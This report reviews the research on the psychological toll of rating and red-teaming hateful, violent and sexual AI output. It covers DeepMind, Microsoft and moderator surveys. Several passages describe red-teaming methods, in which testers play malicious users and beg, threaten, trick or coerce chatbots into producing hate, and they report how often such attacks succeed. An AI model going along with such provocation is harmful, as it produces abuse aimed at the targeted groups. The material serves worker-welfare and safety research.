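# The psychological cost of rating hateful and disturbing AI-generated content

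## Who rates hateful and disturbing AI output, and what does the work involve?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video in response to a written request, or prompt. Some of this output is hateful, violent or sexual, and the companies that build these systems pay people to find and judge it, often before releasing a new model to the public. Raters judge or label the output, either for pay or as recruits to a study. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output so that its developer can find and fix the fault. Both work with generated content, which a model produces, rather than content that people post or record themselves. Generated content can include hate speech, which is language that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, ethnicity or gender. Hateful imagery does the same in pictures, including memes that combine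 pictures and text. Graphic imagery shows violence, injury, death or sexual abuse, whether or not it expresses hatred of a group.

The work resembles that of content moderators, who decide whether users' posts break a platform's rules. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points to documented cases of post-traumatic stress disorder among moderators and warns that red-teamers may face similar exposure. There is little research on raters and red-teamers themselves, so much of the evidence about their welfare comes from studies of moderators and from laboratory experiments.

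### Why developers need human judges

One reason people rate harmful content is to train safety filters. These filters, also called classifiers, are programs trained on examples labelled by people to predict whether a prompt or response is harmful. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of how to train such classifiers, raters read each prompt, wrote one sentence on what the user seemed to want, and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. They could decline to label any prompt.

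Other raters compare several answers to one prompt, and the developer uses their preferences to improve the model's replies. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI contractors who read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise the request, then rate and critique a set of responses. Most of this work concerns helpfulness and tone, but reviewers are told to escalate anything that raises a safety concern.

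Developers also want to know how a model behaves when provoked. For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) at Microsoft collected 1,250 prompts that trained annotators had written to cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They sent each one to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with the content filter off, and people labelled the prompt and response separately. Only 141 responses (11 per cent) contained any harm, seven of them at the top severity. Of the prompts, 329 were hateful, but only 24 of those drew a hateful response, so a rater on a project like this reads far more hate from the annotators who wrote the prompts than from the model.

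Language models now do some of the grading, but people still have to check them. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 apply a written severity scale, it caught 92 per cent of the harms that people had found in prompts but only 48 per cent of those in responses. More than three in four of the harms it flagged in responses were false positives. Harmful responses were rare in the sample, which inflates that share, and GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer graders may well do better, but measuring the improvement would still require human labels. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), another paper on safety evaluation, three experts labelled every response and their majority verdict served as the standard. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) observe that as machines take over routine labelling, people are increasingly left with the complex and sensitive tasks.

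### A rating task from start to finish

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) includes the instructions for a full rating exercise at Google DeepMind. A red-teamer first tries to make a chatbot express hatred of a particular group, such as Black women, in a conversation that lasts 16 turns on average. The conversation then goes to a rater from that group, because the researchers believe that members can best judge attacks on it. She sees the rule at issue, here a ban on promoting hatred, and a reminder to judge whether the chatbot broke it, not whether the user did. She picks one of four answers, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and writes a justification, ideally of three to five sentences, which may draw on facts, feelings or her own experience and may quote the conversation. A second rater does the same. If their answers are at least two steps apart, a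 third rater reads the conversation and both justifications and gives her own verdict.

Matching raters to the attacked group changed the results. Members of the group found a breach of the hate-speech rule in 50 per cent of dialogues, while other raters found one in 41 per cent. Matching also means that raters read abuse aimed at their own group. The 8,360 dialogues took 1,622 hours to rate, or less than six minutes per rating.

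In this exercise the rule fixed the category of harm in advance. Elsewhere the rater chooses the category, sometimes from a one-line guideline. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), a test set for models that work in Albanian, defines racist content as anything that contains hate, stereotyping or demeaning of a demographic group. The Microsoft raters also had to judge severity. They scored each text from 0 (safe) to 3 (high) in all four of their categories, so a racist threat of violence could score above 0 in two of them.

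Much of the difficulty lies in context. The DeepMind raters disagreed over fictional stories that rely on stereotypes, and over whether a disclaimer makes an otherwise offensive answer acceptable. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guidelines also change. In April 2025, raters of Google's Gemini chatbot received new instructions under which repeating a user's hate speech no longer counted as a violation, though generating it still did. To apply such a rule, a rater has to check the conversation to see who introduced the slur. Varsha Bansal reported the new instructions in The Guardian, in an article that the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Google told the newspaper that its policies on hate speech had not changed.

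Rating images is similar but involves less reading. For *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues recruited 637 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and showed each person about 50 images with the prompts used to generate them. The prompts came from a public collection of attempts to trick image generators into harmful output. Raters scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image and, separately, how harmful they thought others would find it. They also marked the kind of harm, such as bias, sexual content or violence. A picture presenting an ethnic group as terrorists, for example, would be marked as bias. Written comments were optional, and a third of the raters never left one.

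Although the instructions told raters to prioritize the image, many also judged the prompt, and some thought the prompt was worse than the image. Raters also had to interpret the image generator's mistakes. One saw a distorted face as a sign of pain, and another said most viewers would assume the red paint in a picture was blood.

Both of these were research exercises, and the DeepMind team paid raters by time spent so that they had no reason to hurry. Commercial raters often work under time limits. One Gemini rater told The Guardian that her time to read, fact-check and rate each response of roughly 500 words had been cut from 30 minutes to 15. Another, Rachael Sawyer, took a job as a "writing analyst". At first she saw violent and sexual output occasionally, but later she worked on nothing else, and she said nobody had warned her.

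### How red-teaming and moderation differ

Red-teamers have to produce the harmful material before anyone can rate it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which they imagine a malicious user, play that user until the model produces something harmful, document the output and the damage it could do, and then start again. The DeepMind red-teamers were given a rule to break, a kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech, a group to target. At the most aggressive setting they could beg, threaten, trick or coerce the chatbot, and they were told that this might feel uncomfortable. Afterwards they made a first assessment of their own dialogue. Preparation can also be unpleasant. In *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a survey and interview study of people who handle harmful content, one red-teamer described reading white supremacist blogs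 to learn how their writers use language.

A content moderator reviews what strangers have posted, including pictures that may show real people, and can see the result of each decision because the post stays up or comes down. A rater's score is used to train or evaluate a model, and she may never learn which. One Gemini rater said that she and her colleagues had no idea where their work was going.

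One person often does several of these jobs. Of the 67 workers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in mid-2023, 25 (37 per cent) did more than one, and four of the nine red-teamers also moderated and labelled. These shares are only a rough guide, because the researchers found respondents through company contacts and referrals, and "labelling" covered any material, AI-generated or not. Overlap was greater in the DeepMind exercise, where 225 of the 313 participants red-teamed and 286 rated, so at least 198 did both. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of company red teams, found that some members also labelled graphic or pornographic images for model training. This overlap complicates the health evidence, because a red-teamer's symptoms may come from moderating.

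### Who employs them

People with accounts on crowd platforms pick up small paid tasks. Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 designers of tasks with sensitive content, all but one in the United States. Nineteen had used Prolific, and 17 had used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace of the same type. The most common sensitive material was hate speech, which 17 had worked with.

Outsourcing firms supply larger and steadier teams. GlobalLogic, owned by Hitachi, started rating for Google in 2023 with 25 "super raters", a group that grew to almost 2,000, most of them in the United States. Workers told The Guardian that after layoffs the firm had roughly 1,500 raters of all grades by September 2025. Starting pay was $16 or $21 an hour. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report, describes a wider pay range at Scale AI, whose clients include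 OpenAI and Microsoft. Its subsidiary Outlier lists expert work at $30 to $50 an hour, while another subsidiary, Remotasks, pays about one cent for tasks that can take hours. The same workers may serve rival developers. The Nation (2025) notes that Kenyan contractors who identified violent and abusive content for OpenAI also rated content for Meta.

Specialist brokers have emerged alongside these firms. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the companies that find lawyers, programmers, bankers and journalists for AI developers, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. OpenAI has hundreds of contractors just to review ChatGPT conversations, and *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that thousands help improve its models.

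The best-paid work may also be the least disturbing. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a doctoral student who earned $100 an hour writing hard reasoning questions for OpenAI and had read that contractors elsewhere received one or two dollars. He concluded that graphic labelling pays the least. His conclusion rests on his own experience and press reports, but the GlobalLogic wages are consistent with it.

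Red-teamers are equally varied, and *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes a range from cybersecurity experts to international crowd workers. Meta and Google have in-house teams, OpenAI has a network of outside specialists, and some developers pay bounties to anyone who finds a fault. But most people who label data work freelance or on short contracts without an employee's protections, Casilli told AFP. Their employment status is at issue in several lawsuits.

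### The psychological terms

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a diagnosed condition that follows trauma and involves unwanted memories, avoidance, low mood and constant alertness. Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering rather than by injury or danger to oneself. An intrusion is a memory of disturbing material that comes to mind involuntarily, and people without PTSD can have them too. Surveys usually count symptoms. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, asked how often respondents had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts. Answers to such questions are not enough to diagnose PTSD.

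Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own values. Pendse and colleagues apply the idea to red-teamers, who write hateful things on purpose. Burnout is exhaustion and detachment after prolonged stress at work, and it can arise in jobs without disturbing content. Desensitisation is the weakening of an emotional response with repeated exposure. It may feel like relief, but one worker in the *AURA* interviews feared that becoming hardened impairs judgement. Negative affect is unpleasant mood, such as fear, anger or distress. Researchers usually measure it with a short questionnaire before and after a task, which gives little information about how the person feels a week later.

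A PTSD diagnosis also depends on what counts as trauma. The fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (DSM-5, 2013) requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Repeated or extreme exposure to the distressing details of such events can qualify, as with police officers who regularly deal with the details of child abuse. Exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures can qualify only if it is part of the person's work. A moderator who reviews footage of killings for a living may therefore meet this criterion, but someone who comes across such footage while browsing at home does not. Symptoms must also last more than a month and cause significant distress or impairment.

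This rule is hard to apply to raters of generated content. It excludes hate speech that demeans a group without threatening or describing death, injury or sexual violence, however distressing that speech is. The rule also refers to traumatic events, and a synthetic picture of a murder doesn't record a real event. The text was written in 2013, before modern image generators, and it is unclear whether such a picture qualifies.

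## How much distress do raters of generated content report?

Few researchers have asked raters of generated content how the work affects them, and the two main surveys produced very different results. In a 2021 DeepMind study, 62 per cent of raters said that rating toxic text had harmed their well-being more than similar work without toxic text. In another DeepMind study a year later, only 6 per cent did. Both surveys covered text from models far weaker than today's, and neither used a clinical questionnaire. A third study, AURA, covered sleep, nightmares and support at work, but most of its respondents were content moderators.

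### Two surveys at DeepMind

The higher figure comes from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), which tested ways to make a language model less toxic. It defined toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Raters read a human-written opening and the model's continuation, then judged how toxic the continuation was and marked any profanity, insults, threats or negativity towards a group. Only some of this material was hate speech, so the survey covers hostile language in general.

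The raters were contractors on Google's internal labelling platform, paid for time worked. Their training took about an hour and included a module on well-being. They decided how long to spend on the task, could alternate it with other work, and could opt out, which some did. Because the improved models rarely produced toxic text, the researchers selected samples so that 30 per cent scored above 0.5 on an automatic toxicity classifier. They went no higher for the raters' sake. The score covered the opening as well as the continuation, and in the main test a quarter of the openings were toxic. Some of the distress may therefore have come from the openings, which people wrote.

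In survey questions shown during the task, raters said whether it had harmed their well-being "much more", "a bit more", "the same" or "less" than similar tasks without negative language. New raters first saw the question after 100 ratings, and returning raters saw it when they started again. It then reappeared about every 2 hours and 45 minutes. Most people answered several times, and the researchers kept each person's most negative answer. Of these answers, 30.2 per cent were "much more", 32.1 per cent "a bit more", 26.4 per cent "the same" and 11.3 per cent "less". The percentages are consistent with a group of 53 people, where each person accounts for almost two percentage points.

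The lower figure comes from *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), which describes the training of Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions with the help of web searches. The participants came from an online crowd platform, lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as a first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the red-teaming task, they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, such as a ban on threats or stereotypes. In the rating task, they read a finished conversation and judged whether Sparrow had broken a rule.

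After each task on a rule about harm, participants reported how much the language in the task had harmed their emotional or psychological well-being, compared with similar tasks without harmful language. The question was much like the one from 2021, and the main change was a fifth possible answer, that they had not seen any harmful language.

The researchers first ran two pilots of the red-teaming task, with 20 and 100 people. Nobody said it had affected them worse than similar tasks. Seven people said it had affected them less, seven said about the same, and everyone else said they had seen nothing harmful. The researchers started the full study with strict limits on the number of examples of each kind of harm, and raised a limit only if participants reported no ill effects. In the full red-teaming task, 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3 per cent) recorded a worse effect than similar work.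 In the rating task, 13 of 209 raters (6.2 per cent) reported a worse effect.

In optional comments, some participants described discomfort not reflected in the percentages. One red-teamer felt bad about typing negative things and stressed that they were not sincere. After comments like this, the researchers added a note to the instructions acknowledging that a conversation might not reflect a person's beliefs. Another participant pointed out that being offered an upsetting topic could be a trigger, even with the option to skip it. Two raters skipped a dialogue about sexual content because it made them uncomfortable, and a third said a conversation about suicide was a sensitive matter for them.

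### Why the two figures are so far apart

Glaese and colleagues found the difference surprising and warned that the studies were not directly comparable. They suggested that mixing harmful topics with harmless ones and letting people skip tasks had helped, but they did not test this.

A simpler explanation is that the Sparrow participants read toxic text much less often. The model behind Sparrow produced harmful language only rarely or when users provoked it. When people tried to make the trained chatbot break a rule, they succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. Some of the rules about harm also had nothing to do with abuse, such as a ban on pretending to have a body. If each pilot participant answered once, 106 of the 120 said they had seen no harmful language.

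The 6 per cent rate is a poor guide to how people react to hateful text, because the total includes raters who saw nothing harmful, which can make the rate look very low. If only 12 per cent of the 209 raters saw harmful language, as in the pilots, that would be about 25 people, and the 13 who reported a worse effect would be roughly half of them. The share who saw harmful language may well have been higher than in the pilots, because the raters were reading other people's attempts to provoke the chatbot.

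The two studies also counted answers differently. Welbl and colleagues kept each rater's most negative answer, which made a high figure more likely because every extra survey was another chance to report a bad day. For example, if each survey had an independent 10 per cent chance of a bad answer, a rater who answered once would have a 10 per cent chance of counting as badly affected. A rater who answered five times would have a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵), even if the work was no worse.

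In practice the effect would be smaller, because a rater who dislikes the task in one survey will probably dislike it in the next. The effect is also unlikely to explain the whole gap. If each survey had a 6.2 per cent chance of a bad answer, a rater would need about 15 independent surveys to have a 62 per cent chance of giving at least one, or about 40 hours of rating at DeepMind's intervals. Keeping the worst answer is a reasonable way to find out whether the work ever felt bad, but it gives little idea of how the work usually felt.

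The Sparrow red-teaming figure has a different weakness because it counts surveys, not people. One person could complete several surveys, so the 12 bad answers may have come from fewer than 12 people. Someone who had one bad session in ten would add one bad answer and nine good ones, whereas the 2021 method would have counted that person as affected.

Sparrow participants could skip any task or rule without penalty. This may have protected them, but it also let the people most likely to react badly to a topic avoid it and never report a reaction. Any protection for raters was only partial, because they had to read a conversation before deciding whether to skip it. The 2021 raters could leave the task altogether, and those who left early may never have answered the survey. Both studies therefore probably underrepresent people who could not tolerate the work.

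The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. The milder complaint was "a bit more" in 2021 but "somewhat more" in 2022, which sounds slightly stronger. The 2021 question was about the task as a whole, so answers could also reflect irritation with the instructions, which raters found ambiguous on points such as satire and quoted insults. The 2022 question was only about exposure to the language. Both asked for a comparison with "similar tasks", and someone used to worse material may answer "less" even if the text is unpleasant. Anthropic avoided this comparison in its own survey by asking reviewers how often they had felt various positive and negative emotions, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

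Of the two, the 2021 survey is the better guide to long periods of work with toxic text, because the researchers controlled how much of it the raters saw and asked them about it repeatedly. But its result isn't a rate of psychological injury. "A bit more" could mean a moment of distaste or an evening spent upset, and the researchers didn't check whether the feeling lasted.

### The AURA study

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, surveyed 67 workers, interviewed 22 people and later discussed the results with 14 people in two workshops. Of the workers surveyed, 51 moderated content, 36 labelled data and only nine red-teamed, with some doing more than one of these jobs. More than three quarters were full-time employees. Several interviewees worked with generated content, but the survey averages mainly reflect moderators in full-time jobs.

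Forty-one of them (61 per cent) spent 30 to 40 hours a week reviewing or producing this material, and 30 (45 per cent) did so for more than four hours at a stretch. The nine red-teamers had less exposure, with a median of 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch. Eight of them had worked with hate speech, compared with 78 per cent of the whole sample.

On average, respondents rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5, between fair and good. People with more hours of exposure a week tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who worked longer without a break (0.43). Weekly exposure statistically accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in sleep, and unbroken hours for about 18 per cent. With only 67 respondents, this difference is too small to show that breaks matter more than total hours. The survey also can't show that the content caused the poor sleep, because long shifts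 can disturb sleep whatever people are looking at.

Respondents rarely had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale. These were somewhat more common among people who slept badly. But a few people can be in serious difficulty even when the average is low, and some written answers were more worrying. Two respondents felt guilty about past decisions and had intrusive thoughts about them outside work. Another could no longer watch or listen to stories about severe violence or crimes against children. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may favour people who had managed to stay in the work. Anyone who left because of nightmares would be missing from the average.

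The researchers also found signs of moral injury. Some people felt it after viewing material that conflicted with their values, and others after red-teaming. Red-teamers could feel worse the more they succeeded at making a model produce harmful output. The researchers did not report how common moral injury was. When they showed the workshop participants a list of 11 problems, moral injury was among the three that drew the least agreement, while psychological and physical symptoms from harmful content were among the six that drew the most. However, only one participant identified as an AI tester, so the workshops are weak evidence about red-teamers.

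The survey also asked about 17 tools that might make the work easier or reduce exposure. Respondents found controls for the speed of video and audio the most useful, followed by automatic warnings and automatic verification. Those who worked longer without a break gave higher scores to blurring and to tools that hide faces. Many respondents had no access to some tools. For example, 26 lacked software that groups similar items, and 23 lacked automatic verification. Others chose not to use the tools they had. One interviewee needed a black-and-white filter, while another viewed images unaltered to understand their context. A prepared list of prompts could help red-teamers, one of whom found it reassuring not to have written the prompts.

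All 67 respondents said they had access to professional support such as therapy, but only 48 (72 per cent) had used it. Five of the nine red-teamers had used it. Respondents rated its usefulness at 3.9 out of 5 on average, the same as journaling and distracting activities and slightly below disconnecting from work (4.1). In interviews, one person called therapy at work a waste because it did not cover problems outside the job, while another valued group sessions because they showed that colleagues had similar experiences. Access may have been less complete than the survey suggests, since one interviewee said the well-being sessions were not for vendors (outside contractors).

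Outside formal support sessions, some people coped better at home, with pets or loud music, and others wanted colleagues nearby. One worker was shocked by what they saw on colleagues' screens while walking through the office, but worried that seeking comfort at home exposed relatives to the material too, like second-hand smoke.

The researchers turned their findings into eight recommendations in four groups:

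- **Recruitment:** tell applicants how the content may affect them, and train workers throughout the job.
- **Tooling:** let workers adjust tools to their own sensitivities, and keep improving the tools in response to their feedback.
- **Adaptive wellness:** offer flexible support, and help colleagues build strong relationships.
- **Retention:** show workers the good that their work does, and give them a career path.

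Workshop participants broadly supported these ideas but saw practical problems. One said that attending a career event would take time from the production hours their employer required. Another feared that if support was flexible, workers would have to organize it themselves. In response, the researchers added that employers should set aside working time for career development at least once a month. They did not test the recommendations in any organization, so the study can't show whether they would reduce distress.

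### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies describe raters' reactions but don't measure distress the way the DeepMind surveys did. Wang and colleagues came closest in their study of AI-generated images. They counted 233 mentions of fear in the raters' 5,372 comments, more than of any other emotion. Nearly half concerned violent content. The next largest group concerned images that raters had marked as not harmful, so an image can unsettle a rater without fitting any category of harm. Distorted faces and children in danger were common causes, and one rater said a grotesque picture had given them chills.

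These counts don't measure the share of raters who felt distressed. Comments were optional, and 90 of the 637 raters wrote more than 20 comments each, so a small group may account for many of the mentions. Raters also consistently judged the images to be more harmful to others than to themselves. Asking raters only about their own reactions may therefore produce lower figures than asking how the same material would affect other people.

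Other recent work relies on interviews and personal accounts. *Organization Matters* asked red-teamers how their organizations protected their mental health, but did not measure their mental health itself. Ryan (2026), in *Trauma behind the algorithm*, draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, and argues that violent content deeply affects workers' emotions, bodies and relationships. He considers data workers and content moderators together, and the material includes recordings of real abuse. His analysis helps explain what severe harm can be like, but does not show how many raters of generated content suffer it.

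Companies that supply raters have made more optimistic claims. In *Protecting the Protectors*, the outsourcing firm TaskUs says it studied the effects of AI annotation and found that its well-being measures can reduce the risks. It doesn't give the sample size, the questions asked or any numerical results. TaskUs sells this kind of labour, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, which have the opposite interest, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The sample included people who rated search results and moderated content as well as those who trained AI models. The survey did not measure distress on a scale, but 70 per cent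 of respondents said an employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62 per cent said their employer offered no mental health support.

By contrast, everyone in AURA reported access to professional support. AURA recruited through companies and reached mostly full-time employees, whereas nearly two thirds of the workers in the union survey were part-time employees or independent contractors. Workers outside steady employment may also be less willing to report distress. One respondent to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, who already had complex PTSD, said that sensitive content caused several problems for their well-being, and that the worst part was having to keep quiet and carry on working for fear of losing the job.

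## What do studies of content moderators add?

Researchers have studied content moderators using standard questionnaires with known cut-offs and, in one study, clinical interviews. The results show that distress is common among moderators who respond, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is across the occupation or how much of it the material causes. How far the results apply to raters depends on how similar the two jobs are.

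### The Spence surveys

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2024) reports the first of two related surveys. The researchers recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and asked them to pass the link to colleagues. Of the 213 people who started the survey, 167 finished it. Respondents had moderated for more than four years on average, and the largest group lived in continental Europe.

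The main measure was the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about the past week that cover anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself. Each answer is scored from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 40. CORC, an organisation that publishes guidance on mental-health measures, puts the cut-off for clinically significant distress at 11. Scores of 15 to 19 count as moderate distress, 20 to 24 as moderate to severe, and 25 or more as severe.

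Of the 188 people who completed the CORE-10, 53.0 per cent scored above the clinical cut-off. The researchers placed 34.6 per cent in a "moderate-to-severe" range, which seems to start at a score of 15. On a separate wellbeing scale, 27.4 per cent scored low, compared with about 15 per cent of the general population.

Some sources also report that 93.1 per cent of respondents had moderate to severe distress, but this figure does not appear in the survey. It probably counts everyone outside the 6.9 per cent who scored in the healthy range, including people with low or mild distress.

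Nobody knows how many moderators saw the invitation and ignored it, and those hurt by the job may have been more likely to respond. Spence and DeMarco (2025) reduced this problem in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* by surveying a single company that moderates for the entertainment industry. Of its roughly 200 moderators, 160 took part. Most were men, and most worked in Asia. They were younger than the first group and had spent less than two years in the job on average.

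Distress was lower in this sample. About a quarter (24.4 per cent) scored in the moderate-to-severe range. A third scored 13 or more, which suggests clinical depression, compared with 47.6 per cent in the first survey. Low wellbeing was about as common as before, at 28.8 per cent. The response rate was high, so these figures describe that company's staff well, although some people may have been guarded because the company circulated the survey link itself. The company also had a wellbeing service designed for moderators, so its staff may be better off than moderators elsewhere.

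Of these moderators, 76.9 per cent saw hate speech and about a third saw child sexual abuse material. The researchers did not compare people by type of content, so they could not isolate the effect of hate speech. Half of the 89 people who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

The second survey also included a 28-question measure of coping. People who tackled problems directly, for example by planning what to do, had less distress and fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, while people who relied on avoidance, such as denial or substance use, had more of both. The paper links emotion-focused coping, such as seeking comfort from others, to lower distress in one passage and higher distress in another.

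An earlier paper, *Content moderator coping strategies* (Spence, Martellozzo and DeMarco, 2024), used the same respondents as the first survey, so it does not add a third sample. Most respondents (83 per cent) talked to colleagues about distressing material, and those who did were less distressed. Talking to people outside work made no measurable difference. People who had started to drink or smoke more since taking the job were more distressed, but the drinking and smoking could be a response to distress as easily as a cause of it. The same doubt applies to coping in general, because people find it easier to plan and solve problems when they feel well.

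### Meta and TikTok moderators in Africa

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. The researchers surveyed 134 moderators from 12 African countries, recruiting them through flyers posted in moderators' online groups. The sample included 78 people who had worked on TikTok, 44 of whom still did, and 49 who used to work on Meta's platforms. The researchers did not recruit current Meta moderators because they feared that those moderators might come under scrutiny for taking part.

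The average CORE-10 score was 21.9. More than half (55 per cent) scored in the two highest bands, and 48 people scored in the severe band alone. The 55 per cent should not be set beside the 34.6 per cent from the first Spence survey, because the African study counted scores from about 20 and the Spence survey apparently counted from 15. The clinical cut-off of 11 allows a fairer comparison:

| Survey | People scored | Recruited through | Above the clinical cut-off |
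|---|---|---|---|
| Spence, Bifulco and colleagues | 188 | Professional networks and social media | 53% |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 | One employer | 43% |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 | Moderators' online groups | 93% |

The last two percentages follow from the number of people the researchers placed in the healthy and low bands. The 93 per cent for Africa is unrelated to the misquoted 93.1 per cent.

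Abdelkadir and colleagues conclude that African moderators are worse off than moderators elsewhere. The gap is too large to dismiss, since the average score at the company in the second Spence survey was 10.7. But they compared the African sample only with moderators at that company, and the two groups differed in more than location. About 66 per cent of the African respondents saw distressing content several times a day, while 29 per cent of the company's moderators saw it daily. Most of the African sample were former moderators, while the company sample had none.

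The paper reports that 78 per cent of Meta moderators and 47 per cent of TikTok moderators were in the two highest bands, but the TikTok figure covers only former moderators. By the paper's own counts, the rate for current and former TikTok moderators together is 30 out of 78, or 38 per cent. The fairest comparison is still between 78 and 47 per cent, because all the Meta respondents had also left.

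The researchers also interviewed 15 of the respondents, who described many sources of distress besides the content, so a high score cannot be put down to disturbing content alone. Some had answered advertisements for "customer service" or "translation" and learned what the job was only in training. Many had moved to another country for the job, and their work permits had then expired. One said his heart failed whenever he saw a police officer. Others described low pay, constant monitoring and counsellors who passed private information to managers. The interviews do not show how common each problem is, because the researchers chose interviewees partly for the detail of their survey answers.

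### From questionnaire scores to diagnoses

The CORE-10 measures general distress and cannot diagnose PTSD. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-funded study, came closer to a diagnosis by using a PTSD questionnaire. The researchers first emailed moderators who worked for contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Of the 166 people in the final sample, 25.9 per cent scored above the cut-off for PTSD and 48.5 per cent above the cut-off on a depression questionnaire. Among the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma, the PTSD figure was 47.8 per cent.

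In the Seattle area, the researchers then compared 19 moderators with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see distressing content. This time they also used clinical interviews. Five of the 19 moderators (26 per cent) scored above the cut-off on the PTSD questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one (5 per cent). Both percentages are imprecise because the group was so small, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat questionnaire scores as diagnoses.

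This study is unusual in having a comparison group, and its results are mixed. Moderators did not differ significantly from the other workers on the PTSD and depression questionnaires. Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe, but part of that difference arose because they rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one, but only one of the other workers did, and the remaining 25 were counted as having no symptoms.

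The findings on depression are harder to explain away. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, and nobody in the comparison group did. Eleven of the 19 moderators had experienced major depression at some point, compared with seven of the 26 people in the comparison group, although some of the moderators' episodes may have come before the job. Hazardous drinking, however, was more common in the comparison group.

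Apart from the diagnoses that doctors made for a lawsuit in Kenya, there is little clinical detail about individual moderators. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one exception, a case from a Barcelona hospital. A 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history developed PTSD after five years of moderating material that included sexual assault and paedophilia. For a year she had daily panic attacks, along with intrusive images, insomnia and nightmares. She feared for her son's safety and avoided being with him. Most of her symptoms persisted despite psychological treatment and sertraline, an antidepressant.

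Her symptoms closely matched what she had seen and began after she took the job, so the work is a likely cause. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and hers involved images of real abuse.

### Exposure, cause and what happens after people leave

Most of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning researchers questioned each person once. None assessed moderators before they started the job. A high score may therefore reflect the content, working conditions, earlier illness or trouble at home. True prevalence may be higher or lower than reported, because open surveys may attract distressed people, while surveys of current staff, like AURA, miss those who have left.

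If the content causes distress, people who see more of it should usually be worse off. The evidence partly supports this. In the first Spence survey, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 3.4 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it less than once a month. In the second, moderators who saw it daily scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group scored almost the same as those who saw it less often, which looks more like a threshold than a steady rise. In the African survey, distress was 0.9 points higher for each step on a seven-step scale of exposure.

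Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between moderators' distress and the number of hours a day they spent on distressing content. Most spent about four hours or less, perhaps because employers capped the time, so the study had little chance of detecting harm from longer daily exposure.

Workplace conditions may matter more than frequency of exposure. In the first Spence survey, exposure explained about 3 per cent of the variation in distress beyond what age, sex, location and time in the job explained. Answers to three questions about work explained a further 23 per cent. The questions were whether people talked to colleagues about distressing material, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. Once the researchers took these answers into account, the difference in distress between people with daily and rare exposure fell from 3.4 points to 1.1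 and was no longer statistically significant.

Spence, Bifulco and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a supportive workplace protects people. Alternatively, moderators with daily exposure may also have tended to have worse workplaces. Testing for protection would require checking whether exposure had a smaller effect on people with supportive colleagues, which the researchers do not report doing. They acknowledge that feeling unable to take a break may itself be a symptom of distress.

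Symptoms can outlast the job. Abdelkadir and colleagues found that former TikTok moderators averaged 21.1 on the CORE-10 and current ones 17.2. Former moderators' scores were not measurably lower among those who had left longer ago. In interviews, one former Meta moderator described flashbacks and fears of blood and of dying in a road accident.

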